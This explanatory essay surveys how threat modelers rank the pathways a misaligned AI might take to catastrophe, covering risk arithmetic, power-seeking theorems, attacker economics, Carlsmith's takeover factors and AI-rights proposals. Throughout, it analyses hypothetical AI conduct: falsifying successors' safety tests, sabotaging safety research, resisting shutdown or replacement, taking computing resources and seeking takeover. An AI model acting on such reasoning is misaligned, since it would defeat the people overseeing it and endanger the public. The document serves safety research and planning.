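# How threat modelers decide which pathway to catastrophe a misaligned AI system would take

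## What it means to rank pathways to catastrophe

To rank pathways to catastrophe, threat modelers suppose that an AI system has come to act against its builders' intentions. They list the ways it could do very great harm and put them in order, so that limited testing, monitoring and money go first where they matter most. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of research on AI risk, recounts that Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised the underlying worry decades ago. The ranking is hard because there is no record of such catastrophes to count. An insurer can rank the causes of house fires from past claims, but a threat modeler has to argue for an order from theory, tests and smaller incidents.

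### The basic terms

A misaligned AI system is one that acts on aims its developers did not intend and would reject. Suppose a company trains a programming assistant to repair faulty software, but the assistant picks up the aim of making the tests pass by any means, so it rewrites the tests instead of fixing the software.

Published definitions differ in breadth. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, call a system misaligned when it pursues unintended objectives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts any propensity to behave in ways that conflict with what developers, users or society intend, and one of its examples is a chatbot that threatened a user with blackmail. For ranking pathways the narrower sense is the useful one, since a system that misbehaves at random has no route for anyone to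 predict. (Words such as "aim" and "attempt" describe patterns in what a system does. They leave open whether it experiences anything.)

A misaligned AI system does not necessarily cause harm because, as Uuk and colleagues note, people may still control it through other safety measures. A planner therefore has to consider those measures as well as the system. A threat model covers both by stating who or what could cause harm, by what means and against which defences. For example, an AI system with write access to a company's code tries to insert a hidden flaw, and human reviewers and an automated monitor could catch it. In more familiar threat models the attacker is a person, and developers do use the method to anticipate misuse by people, but here the attacker is the company's own AI system. *Threat Model Literature Review*, a survey of arguments about how misaligned AI could lead to existential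 catastrophe, examines each argument for a development model, which explains how the dangerous system comes to exist, and a risk model, which explains how it goes on to do damage. Rankings of pathways mostly concern the risk model.

A pathway is a sequence of steps from a system's first harmful act to a catastrophic outcome. For example, a system falsifies its successor's safety tests, and the developer releases the successor because of the results. The successor has a fault that nobody found, and it later shuts down power grids across a continent in winter.

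Catastrophe, the loosest of the four terms, roughly means harm that is very large and very hard to undo, such as a pandemic that kills a sizeable part of humanity. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, sort outcomes into three grades by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). "Deviation" covers events that cause some harm and are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, and the case they have in mind is human extinction. A planner has to specify the grade before ranking routes, because a route that could easily cause a bounded disaster may be a very poor route to extinction. Two people who disagree about the ranking may simply have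 different grades in mind.

### Intermediate and final pathways

Final pathways are those that end in the catastrophe itself. Journalists mostly write about this kind. For example, ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) describes an unstoppable engineered disease and a nuclear war, and mentions a study by the research institute RAND that examined both.

An intermediate pathway stops earlier, at a state that makes a later catastrophe possible or more likely. The standard example is corrupted safety research. If an AI system secretly spoils an experiment on how to detect deception, the sabotage doesn't kill anyone directly, but the developer may then trust a system it should not. Developers tend to plan around intermediate pathways. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, assesses eight pathways in its February 2026 risk report, including the poisoning of future models' training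 data, and most of them are intermediate.

Early steps toward a catastrophe and complete pathways to one do not belong in the same ranking. Corrupted safety research, for example, could be an early step toward an engineered pandemic. A list that ranks the two side by side either counts the same disaster twice or compares the likelihood of one step with the likelihood of a whole pathway. The step will usually look more likely, but that doesn't show which pathway is more dangerous.

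### Who makes rankings, and what for

Developers use rankings to decide which behaviours to test for before a release and which activities to watch afterwards. A monitoring team that can review only part of a system's activity has to choose which part. Some developers' published safety frameworks include simple risk matrices, which are grids that sort risks by likelihood and impact.

Research funders, by contrast, must decide which defences to pay for before anyone needs them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) addresses this kind of decision. It asks researchers to assess what AI systems can do to undermine control (their capabilities) and how often and why they do it (their propensities). *Threat Model Literature Review* likewise judges each argument by how well it helps in choosing among research projects, and marks some down for being too vague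 to suggest any.

Governments also create a demand for rankings but leave others to produce them. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI makes loss of control one of four systemic risks that developers must assess. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces the Code's definition, which concerns humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and lists possible sources, including deception, self-replication and power-seeking, without ranking them. Stix and colleagues report that California requires developers to identify and report loss-of-control incidents, and that a US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely such scenarios are.

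Uuk and colleagues advise regulators with limited resources to give attention to loss of control in proportion to the evidence for it, without drawing resources away from better-supported risks. They also warn that risks with complicated causes tend to look less well supported than risks with simple ones, even when the danger is comparable, so a regulator who ranks by strength of evidence will tend to favour short, simple pathways. Funding tests that are useful under several rankings would partly remedy this. Tests of persuasion and autonomous replication, for instance, bear on misuse by people as well as on misaligned systems.

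### The arithmetic of a ranking

The risk from a single pathway is a product of four factors. For pathway *i*:

**risk from *i* = P(misaligned) × P(attempts *i*, given misaligned) × P(succeeds, given attempt) × harm**

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for loss of control that correspond fairly well to the probabilities. A harmful propensity bears on whether a system is misaligned and on what it attempts. Sufficient capabilities and an enabling environment mainly affect whether an attempt succeeds. The environment includes the system's affordances, meaning the tools, permissions and access that people have given it.

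The ranking of pathways depends on which factor a planner looks at. In an example with invented numbers, two pathways would cause equal harm, and each misaligned system attempts at most one of them.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attempt, given a misaligned system | 60% | 5% |
| Chance of success, given an attempt | 1% | 20% |
| Chance of catastrophe, given a misaligned system | 0.6% | 1.0% |
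| Share of that risk which an affordable defence removes | 90% | 30% |
| Risk removed, in percentage points | 0.54 | 0.30 |

A misaligned system is twelve times as likely to attempt route A as route B, but route B carries more risk (1.0% against 0.6%). The next unit of money is still better spent on route A, because the defence against it works much better. All three rankings are correct, so saying that a misaligned system would "most likely" take route A does not establish which route deserves the most worry or the most funding.

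The table leaves out the chance that a system is misaligned in the first place, because that chance multiplies the risk of every route equally. If that chance is 10%, the two risks become 0.06% and 0.10%, in the same order as before. People who strongly disagree about whether AI systems will be misaligned can therefore agree on a ranking. The chance of misalignment does matter when comparing misaligned systems with another danger, such as terrorism. It also matters when there are several kinds of misalignment, each likely to lead to a different route. A system that shirks hard work would not attempt the same things as one that wants to outlast its replacement, so the planner has to calculate the risks separately for each kind and add up the results.

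An intermediate pathway, such as spoiled safety research, does harm by making a later catastrophe more likely. If spoiled research raises the chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 5%, its harm term is 0.03 of a catastrophe. Threat modelers have to estimate both percentages, and it is seldom obvious how.

Multiplying guesses has a precedent in this field. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith split the case for catastrophe from power-seeking AI into six claims, gave each a probability, and multiplied them to reach about 5% by 2070. *Threat Model Literature Review* praises the breakdown for showing where people disagree, but objects that it may bias the total downwards, because people are reluctant to put any claim near 100% even when they should. If six claims each deserve 99%, their product is 94%, but if someone gives each of them 90% instead, the product is 53%. The more steps a planner writes out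 for a route, the less likely it will look, so a route described in ten steps can rank below one described in two merely because it was analysed in more detail.

### Four assumptions inside any ranking

Every ranking depends on the assumptions that the list of pathways is complete, that the drawbacks of each pathway and the AI system's aims and competence are known, and that defences stay as they are. Each of these assumptions can be wrong even if the others hold.

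Completeness is the hardest to check because nobody has written down the missing entries. Carlsmith treated the 5% as a lower bound for this reason, since it leaves out catastrophes that break one of the six claims. Anthropic lists eight pathways and then adds a heading for "Other pathways." That heading acknowledges that the list may be incomplete, but it describes no steps, so it is difficult to assign it a probability or identify what would defend against it. A missing pathway need not change the order of the listed ones, but it does undermine any claim that the top one is the main danger.

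The difficulty and risk of a pathway have to be judged for the AI system, and human experience is a doubtful guide to them. A burglar fears prison and needs sleep, whereas an AI system may be able to run many copies of itself easily but be unable to sign a lease. Difficulty also depends on what people have allowed the system to do. Stix and colleagues distinguish affordances, which they define as the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that are available to a system, from permissions, the authorisations to use them. A change in either can suddenly make a difficult pathway easy, even if the system itself has not changed.

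The invented numbers above rest on assumptions about the system choosing the route. Route B succeeds twenty times as often as route A, yet most misaligned systems attempt A. They may misjudge the odds, or A may take fewer resources or give them something they want that B does not. A competent system that cared only about success would choose B, which would change the whole first row of the table. So any estimate of what a system will attempt depends on a view of what it wants and how well it plans, even if the planner has not written that view down.

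The assumption about defences fails when the adversary is adaptive, meaning that it changes route in response to a defence. Suppose that a developer blocks route A completely. If the systems that would have taken it do nothing instead, total risk falls from 1.6% to 1.0%. But if one in ten of them switches to route B, attempts on B rise from 5% to 11%, and at a 20% chance of success total risk is 2.2%, which is higher than before the defence. Blocking A increases total risk whenever more than one in twenty switch. These figures assume that the systems that switch also succeed 20% of the time, and less able systems might do worse. Even so, a table of risks drawn up before a defence exists is not enough to work out the defence's value.

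### When no system chooses a route

The identity and everything built on it concern what researchers call active loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also describes passive loss of control, in which people hand important decisions to AI systems whose workings are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. For example, a bank might let an AI system approve loans, and its competitors might follow. Once the staff who could have checked the decisions have moved on, nobody at any of the banks can explain how credit is allocated. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts both forms as loss of control, and includes gradual change in which AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence.

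*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, disruption alone can make humans lose control, even if no AI system gains it. The paper cites work by Kulveit and colleagues on how ordinary incentives could lead economies, cultures and states to each drift away from human preferences.

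A ranking of a system's choices cannot cover slow, passive loss of control, even with another row in the table, because it can happen without any system attempting anything. Every system involved could be doing exactly what its developers intended. The chance of an attempt would then be zero, so the identity would give a risk of zero even though the harm still occurred. Estimating that harm would require studying competition between firms and the habits of institutions. The defences differ too, since a monitor that looks for sabotage would find none. These differences do not make passive loss of control less likely or less serious than the active kind, but researchers have studied it less. The *International AI Safety Report* observes that active, unintended scenarios have received the most attention, and Uuk and colleagues leave passive ones out of their assessment.

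Gradual delegation also changes how likely a misaligned system that chooses its pathway is to take each one. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to put AI systems into higher-stakes work with broader affordances and permissions. A pathway that ranks low today because a misaligned system would lack the access to complete it may rise in the ranking as people grant that access for ordinary reasons.

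## Arguments from goals: what instrumental convergence predicts about the route

A threat modeler needs some view of what a misaligned system wants to estimate what it will attempt, but developers cannot yet reliably read a system's goals from its inner workings. One response is to look for actions a system would take whatever its goals. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful, such as resources and staying switched on. If the thesis holds, a threat modeler can predict part of a system's route without knowing its final goal.

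### From many goals to a few shared means

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro proposed the idea of instrumental convergence in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in a 2012 paper and a 2014 book. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* sets out their reasoning before criticising it. The reasoning starts from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any final goal. One agent might want to calculate digits of pi, and another to put a company's logo on the moon. Neither is likely to succeed if someone destroys it or rewrites its goal, and both would usually do better with more energy and computing power. Bostrom concludes that agents of many kinds would probably try to preserve themselves, protect their goals from change, improve their own reasoning, develop technology and acquire resources.

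Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, treats everything on Bostrom's list as a form of power and builds an argument for catastrophe around it. These are the six claims behind Carlsmith's estimate of about 5%, which Carlsmith raised to more than 10% in 2022. Each assumes the ones before it, and all concern the period up to 2070:

1. People will be able to build, at a bearable cost, AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power would do for those plans.
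2. People will have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

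Instrumental convergence matters most for the third and fourth claims, because it connects ordinary faults in a system's goals to power-seeking. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends electricity to only one of the two towns it should supply. This could do serious harm, but it doesn't threaten humanity's future. The system would be far more dangerous if it broke into other computers to work out better ways of supplying that town, or if it resisted engineers who tried to take it off the grid. Carlsmith expects that, by default, faults like this one will lead systems that plan well to seek power, because power helps with almost any objective.

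Carlsmith presents this as an empirical claim that could be false. A grid system might never consider plans that involve gaining power, perhaps because training had discouraged them. The report's early evidence comes from a game of hide-and-seek in which OpenAI trained two teams of simple AI agents. The trainers rewarded hiders only for staying out of sight and seekers only for spotting them, yet both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps around them. So agents can learn that resources are useful without being directly rewarded for holding them. But nobody trained these agents to leave the blocks alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether such training would remove the behavior.

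Carlsmith answers the common objection that plenty of intelligent people show little interest in power by arguing that getting it usually demands too much of them. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. On this view, nearly all agents have some incentive to seek power, but it is often weak, and whether they act on it depends on their circumstances. Carlsmith's later analysis of incentives starts from this point.

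### Why shared means do not pick out a route

Carlsmith's report also lists, without ranking them, ways a system might gain power, including hacking, money, hired labour, political influence, new technology and weapons. A system's main route could even be largely peaceful, such as selling goods and services that people want. Carlsmith adds that a tendency to seek power does not imply a willingness to use any particular method. For example, training might remove a system's readiness to harm people directly but leave it willing to deceive them.

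A system that needs money for some further purpose could steal it through a cyberattack, persuade a rich person to hand it over, or earn it through honest trade. All three serve the same sub-goal, so knowing the sub-goal doesn't help threat modelers predict which one the system would choose. The same is true of removing opposition. A system could do that with a pathogen or through persuasion, and a system that people were happy to work with might have little opposition to remove.

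### The theorem of Turner and colleagues

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a mathematical version of part of this argument. A building with two doors is enough to explain the main idea:

```
corridor
├── left door
│   └── shut down for good
└── right door
    ├── calculate digits of pi
    ├── sort a library
    └── tend a greenhouse
```

An agent chooses between two doors and cannot come back. The left door leads to shutdown, and the right door leads to a choice of three other endings, each permanent. The agent cares only about which ending it reaches, so its goal can be described by giving each ending a score. The scores 10, 6, 3 and 0 can be assigned to the four endings in 24 ways. In 6 of them shutdown gets the 10, so the agent goes left. In the other 18 an ending behind the right door gets the 10, so the agent goes right. If all 24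 goals are equally likely, the agent goes right three times out of four, although none of the goals gives any value to power or to having options.

Turner and colleagues prove the general result for Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves among a finite set of states and collects a reward in each. They compare two actions that lead to separate parts of the environment. Suppose relabeling the states turns everything possible after the first action into something possible after the second. Then, for any set of rewards, the second action is optimal under at least as many assignments of those rewards to states as the first is.

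The proof works by swapping scores. If a goal favours the left door, exchanging its scores for shutdown and the greenhouse produces a goal that favours the right door. Each goal that favours the left door has its own partner that favours the right, which guarantees only that at least as many goals favour the right door as the left. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) strengthened this guarantee and showed that, in a small example environment, avoiding shutdown is best for at least three quarters of the rearrangements of the scores.

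Shutdown fits the pattern because these models usually represent it as a single state with no way out, while an agent that stays on can reach many others. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents that maximise their long-run average reward would tend to avoid shutdown. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else.

The theorem is much less useful for predicting what happens behind the right door. Each of the three endings there is best for 6 of the 24 goals, so each has a probability of one quarter. These probabilities would be the same if the endings were worlds in which the agent got its way by cyberattack, by pathogen and by persuasion. Treating every rearrangement of the scores as equally likely makes the agent likely to choose the right door, but it also makes the endings behind it equally likely. To rank them,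 a planner has to add information about the agent's goals or the drawbacks of each route.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem is about counts of goals. To turn a count into a forecast, a planner has to assume that goals come from a symmetric distribution, in which swapping the scores of two endings doesn't change how likely a goal is. Developers try hard to break that symmetry. If training gave nine systems in ten a goal that scored shutdown highest whenever their operators asked for it, then nine in ten would go left, however many other goals were possible. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but they answer that it may still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

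The agent must also be optimal, meaning it always finds the plan with the highest score. Turner and colleagues accept that even very capable trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments, though they expect their main conclusions to carry over. Turner and Tadepalli later extended the results to some non-optimal decision-makers, provided changing their goals redirects their behaviour in the right way.

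The agent must also care about more than its next state, or it would have no reason to prefer the door with more behind it. And the choice has to be hard to reverse, because an agent that could walk back into the corridor would lose nothing by trying the left door first. Turner and colleagues describe one environment in which gaining power is a detour for most goals.

### Does usefulness lead to catastrophe?

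The philosopher David Thorstad objects to such theorems in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and extends the criticism to the informal argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Thorstad mainly objects that people treat support for one claim as support for much stronger ones. It is fairly easy to show that power would help with many goals. It is harder to show that many agents would pursue power, and harder still to show that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Carlsmith's conclusion needs the strongest of these claims. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too.

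Carlsmith could reply that a misaligned system may lack those scruples. Thorstad doubts that it would lack them so completely, since language models already understand moral reasons well. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and to say whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

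This is decent evidence that the model understands what people want, but Carlsmith had already argued that the hard part is getting a system to *pursue* what people want for its own sake. An answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about that. Experiments that give a model tools and a reason to resist replacement are a better test.

Thorstad's most interesting objection to the theorem itself is about its reliance on counting states. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. In the two-door building, this would mean dividing "shut down for good" into nine rooms where the agent does nothing but count sheep. Nine of the twelve endings are now behind the left door, so the agent goes left three times out of four. If adding harmless states really changed the agent's choice, the danger would be easy to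 fix. If it wouldn't, because any sensible agent would treat the nine rooms as much the same, then counting states was already a poor guide to the agent's behaviour.

Rankings of pathways can have the same problem. A planner who lists five kinds of cyberattack and one kind of persuasion, and treats all six as equally likely, will conclude purely because of how they wrote the list that cyberattack is five times as likely as persuasion.

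### Systems with random goals, and systems with trained ones

Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that an agent's desires are random, and still finds less convergence than Bostrom does. Gallow proves that in any one-off choice between two acts, random desires are equally likely to favour either. This is compatible with Turner and colleagues' result because the set-ups differ. An agent making a one-off choice between seizing a data centre and leaving it alone has nothing left to decide afterwards, and it may care about the seizure itself as much as about the results. The agent in the building has another choice to make after the right-hand door, and can pick the best of three endings. Gallow agrees that in sequences like that, random desires tend to favour acts that leave more choices for later.

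Gallow also finds that agents with random desires lean towards acts with predictable results and, in many decisions, towards keeping the desires they have. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the second finding in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), arguing that a rational agent need not preserve its goals. A preference for having more choices in the future can also lead an agent to risk its survival. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Random desires make the agent more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices.

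These tendencies can also conflict. In a reply to critics, Gallow observes that there are more plans that involve gaining power, but that their results are harder to predict, and admits to having no idea which effect would be stronger.

Real systems do not get their goals at random, though. Thorstad argues that we learn very little about an agent from the fact that most rearrangements of its values would make it dangerous. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help her across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most rearrangements of an ordinary person's values would favour one of the three crimes, but upbringing doesn't arrange values at random. The faulty goals produced by training that Thorstad reviews are mostly close to the intended ones. For example, one agent trained to open chests with keys went on to collect keys and ignore the chests.

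If dangerous systems also have goals that narrowly miss the intended ones, a system's training history should be a better guide to its likely route than any count of possible goals. A system that cares about its test scores, for example, has an obvious reason to tamper with tests but no obvious reason to start a pandemic. However, Thorstad's examples come mainly from very simple agents, so they can't establish what faults much more capable systems would have.

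### Why power cannot rank every route

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis without relying on a count of endings. Tarsney measures power by the range of outcomes, and of probabilities of outcomes, that an agent could bring about. If one position offers everything that another does and more, an agent with a random goal is more likely to choose the first. Survival roughly passes this test, because an agent that stays on can usually do nothing and get whatever would have happened if it had been shut off. Tarsney admits that most real choices open some possibilities and close others.

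Tarsney proves that when neither position includes the other, no general ranking by power can predict what every kind of random agent would choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome to a 50% chance, with the other three sharing the rest equally. The table gives each agent's chance of an outcome it likes.

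| | Can rule out one outcome | Can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that likes three of the four outcomes | 100% | 83% |
| Agent that likes only one of the four | 33% | 50% |

An agent that is easy to please wants to block the one outcome it dislikes, while an agent that is hard to please wants to push for the one it likes. Neither position is more powerful for every agent. The usefulness of a real route also depends on what the system wants. A system that only wanted to avoid replacement might just need a way to block one decision by its developer, while a system that wanted a particular scientific result might need laboratories, staff and years of work. A planner who knew only that both systems want power would have no reason to expect the same route from each.

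Tarsney thinks the instrumental convergence thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every goal would favour seeking such power, unless the agent already expected to do very well without it or stood to lose a lot by trying. The thesis may predict little in a world of many strong competitors, where no agent can hope for that much power and seeking it is risky. Two threat modelers could therefore accept every theorem here and still disagree about the route, because one imagines a single dominant system and the other many systems that keep each other in check.

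### Guarding the shared steps

Instrumental convergence gives planners a good reason to guard early steps that many routes share. Suppose four pathways all begin with a system taking computing resources without permission, and a planner doesn't know which pathway is most likely. A control that stops half of these thefts on every pathway halves the total risk, however likely each pathway is. If the control instead stops half of the attempts at the last step of one pathway, it removes between none and half of the risk, depending on how likely that pathway is, and the system can still switch to one of the other three.

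Guarding a step works only against routes that pass through it. A system that gained influence through honest trade might never steal computing power, and a system whose owners had already given it plenty would have no need to. The early steps also differ in how well theory supports them. Gallow's results lend some support to the prediction that a system will resist changes to its goals, and almost none to the prediction that it will pursue resources in general. Tarsney's results support the predictions that a system will seek both survival and resources, but under idealised conditions. A planner needs evidence about actual systems to decide which step to guard first.

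The instrumental convergence thesis is only a weak guide to how a system would rank the final routes. An agent that values its options has some reason to avoid destroying things it would later use. A pandemic would kill the people who run power stations and make computer chips, so a system that depended on them might do better with persuasion or trade. But that reason weakens as machines take over the work, and a system that expected people to shut it down might see them mainly as a threat. Even with the same final goal, a system's best route would depend on what it stood to lose by each option.

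## Arguments from cost: least effort and attacker economics

Least-effort reasoning is the inference that an agent will take the easiest route to what it wants. For example, a system that wants to avoid replacement might falsify one test of its successor, or it might try to take over the company that plans to replace it. Falsifying the test takes far less work, so a threat modeler might rank it first. This reasoning appeals to planners because they can often tell which of two routes takes less effort without knowing what the system ultimately wants. It also tends to lead them to rank intermediate pathways higher, since one quiet step takes less effort than a whole catastrophe.

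### What happens when a route closes

Least-effort reasoning also implies that if a developer blocks the easiest route, the system should take the next easiest. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a slightly different prediction in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital's online encyclopedia of AI alignment. He expects the system to take the open route most similar to the blocked one.

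In Yudkowsky's example, programmers give an AI system the goal of making people happy. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin, so the programmers penalise that, and it switches to cocaine. They penalise every drug it might force on anyone, and it considers paying people to administer heroin, then an advertising campaign to persuade them to take it voluntarily. Each penalty removes a plan but leaves the goal behind it, and whatever made that plan attractive probably makes similar plans attractive too.

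The route nearest to a blocked one may not be the easiest. A thief who finds the cash box locked might search the desk for more cash, which is the nearest alternative, or pick up a laptop lying by the door, which is the easiest. After blocking one kind of tampering with test results, a developer should watch for other kinds of tampering on Yudkowsky's view, but on the least-effort view should watch whatever is now easiest, even if it looks quite different.

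Yudkowsky expects this pattern only in systems that search for plans based on their consequences, and only where nobody can list all the neighbouring plans. In noughts and crosses, a programmer could forbid the centre square and check that no other square serves the same purpose. The real world is too complicated for that check. People often behave the same way when they expect to get away with it. After lawmakers ban a profitable practice, for example, businesses tend to adopt a similar one that barely satisfies the letter of the new law.

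In the comments on the Arbital entry, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objects that sensible developers would not build a system that maximises a fixed goal minus a list of penalties, because that design looks hopeless from the start. The objection is fair to the example, but developers who train a model against each bad behaviour they catch are doing something similar. The pattern might therefore appear even if nobody writes down a penalty.

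### From the cheapest route to the best one

A cheap route is a poor choice if it usually fails and failure is expensive. Attacker economics takes this into account by comparing each option's gain, cost, chance of success and penalty for failure:

**value = pG − (1−p)L − c**

Here *p* is the chance of success, *G* the gain from success, *L* the loss from failure, and *c* the cost of trying, which the attacker incurs whether or not the attempt succeeds. The attacker chooses the option with the highest value, provided it is better than doing nothing.

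In a made-up example, success is worth 100, failure is worth −50, and doing nothing is worth 0. Route A takes little effort but is unreliable, while route B takes a lot of effort but is fairly reliable.

| | Route A | Route B | Route B after a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (*p*) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Expected gain (*pG*) | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Expected loss ((1−*p*)*L*) | 35 | 20 | 35 |
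| Cost (*c*) | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Value | −7 | +20 | −25 |

Under least-effort reasoning, the attacker would choose route A because it costs a tenth as much as route B. Under the fuller rule, the attacker would choose route B, and route A would be worse than doing nothing. The two methods agree when the routes have the same gain, chance of success and penalty, because then only the cost differs. Planners who rely on least effort in effect assume that these three factors are equal.

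In the last column, a defence halves B's chance of success. Both routes are now worth less than nothing, so the system is deterred from attacking. A weaker defence would also have worked, because B stops being worthwhile once its chance of success falls below about 47%.

If route A instead had a 40% chance of success, it would be worth +8, and the same defence on B would shift the system to A. An earlier example assumed this switching, which occurs because an adaptive adversary moves to its next-best route if that route is still better than doing nothing. Critics of US bioterrorism risk assessments objected to fixed probabilities of attack for a similar reason.

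The comparison also depends heavily on valuing inaction at zero. Suppose the system expects its developer to shut it down anyway, which it values at −50, the same as failure. Route A, at −7, is then much better than waiting. The system would try route A with any chance of success above about 1.3%, because failure would leave it little worse off than waiting. Salib and Goldstein (2026) likewise argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the threat of legal penalties would do very little to deter a misaligned AI, because it already expects people to turn it off or change its goals.

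### Carlsmith on when takeover is worth trying

Carlsmith has since applied the same kind of comparison to an AI system deciding whether to take over the world. The system needs the planning ability that the earlier argument assumed, but it must also consider plans that involve takeover and care about outcomes far enough ahead for a takeover to help. For example, taking over the world won't help someone get coffee in five minutes if the takeover would take longer than that.

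For systems that meet these conditions, Carlsmith identifies five factors, which roughly match the terms of the formula.

| Carlsmith's factor | Closest term |
|---|---|
| How likely the system thinks success is | *p* |
| Ambition: how much it values the world it would control | *G* |
| How much it dislikes a failed attempt | *L* |
| Inhibition: how much it dislikes what it must do along the way | part of *c* |
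| How satisfied it is with its best harmless option | value of doing nothing |

Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI takeover depends heavily on the assumption that the system could take over very easily and in many ways. If success is nearly certain, the system can ignore the penalty for failure, and if it has many routes, it can find one that its inhibitions don't rule out. Even a slight preference for being in charge is then enough to motivate a takeover. In Bostrom's example, a system that has to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists.

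That plan looks much worse if takeover can fail. Suppose the system is already 99.99% sure that it has its paperclip. Further checking can raise that probability by at most 0.01 percentage points, while a 1% chance that people respond by destroying the paperclip would lower it by about one point, a hundred times as much. Weak ambitions are therefore not enough to motivate takeover once success is uncertain, and threat modelers have to ask how much the system wants what it would gain.

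The factors also differ from route to route. A route that destroys things the system would later use has a lower *G* than a quiet one. Inhibitions can also change how the routes rank. If training gave a system a strong aversion to deceiving people, and route B required deception, that might add 30 to B's cost and lower its value from +20 to −10. Carlsmith thinks even fairly crude training against obvious misbehaviour could stop a system with only a few routes open, though it would be much less reliable against one with many.

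Carlsmith's analysis also covers smaller acts, such as resisting shutdown or misleading a supervisor. These may gain a system far less than a takeover would, but they can still be its best option if they are likely to work and the penalty is mild. The framework assumes that the system chooses rationally and judges its chances reasonably well. It doesn't assign numbers to its five factors, so two people can accept all five and still disagree about what a system would do.

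### Would trade be cheaper than conflict?

Even a system with no inhibitions might decide that violence isn't worthwhile. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that a misaligned system could get much of what it wants by selling its work and buying resources lawfully. War destroys wealth and might fail, and other AI systems would have their own reasons to resist a would-be conqueror. Barnett also doubts that AI systems would naturally unite against humans, since people with conflicting values often live alongside each other without trying to conquer each other. In the formula, lawful work raises the value of the peaceful option. If that option were worth 30, the system would do worse by choosing even the undefended route B, at +20.

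Salib and Goldstein think this option is mostly missing today, because the law treats an AI system as its owner's property and lets the owner take whatever the system earns. They model humans and AI systems as two players who can each attack the other or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each instead of 3,000.

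Their remedy is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. A contract not to attack would be worthless because no court would survive an attack to enforce it, but courts can enforce small deals, such as computing power in return for a vaccine. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 deals both have earned more than the 5,000 either would gain from a successful attack. *Against Coercion (2026)* similarly proposes that AI systems legally own their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computing power they run on. It adds that such a contract would protect AI systems from one another as well as from people.

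Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and suggest that including it would generally just increase the number of deals needed to make peace worth more than attacking. With their numbers, this is true only for an extremely patient system. If each deal is worth 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series of deals is worth only 3,000, while attacking is worth 5,000. A system that expects its developer to replace it next month would likewise gain too little from future deals. Bigger deals would make peace more attractive, and the numbers are only illustrative, but the argument works only if the system expects a long future.

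Keeping the peace through contract rights also requires trust. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that even with these rights, each side should attack if it expects the other to. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question (2026)* similarly finds that an AI system that values peace above confrontation will cooperate if people trust it, but that if it values confrontation at least as much, the only stable outcome is conflict. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch (2026)* reports the worry that rights would outlaw the switch people need to stop a dangerous system, and replies that a shutdown procedure could be at least as safe and workable with rights as without them.

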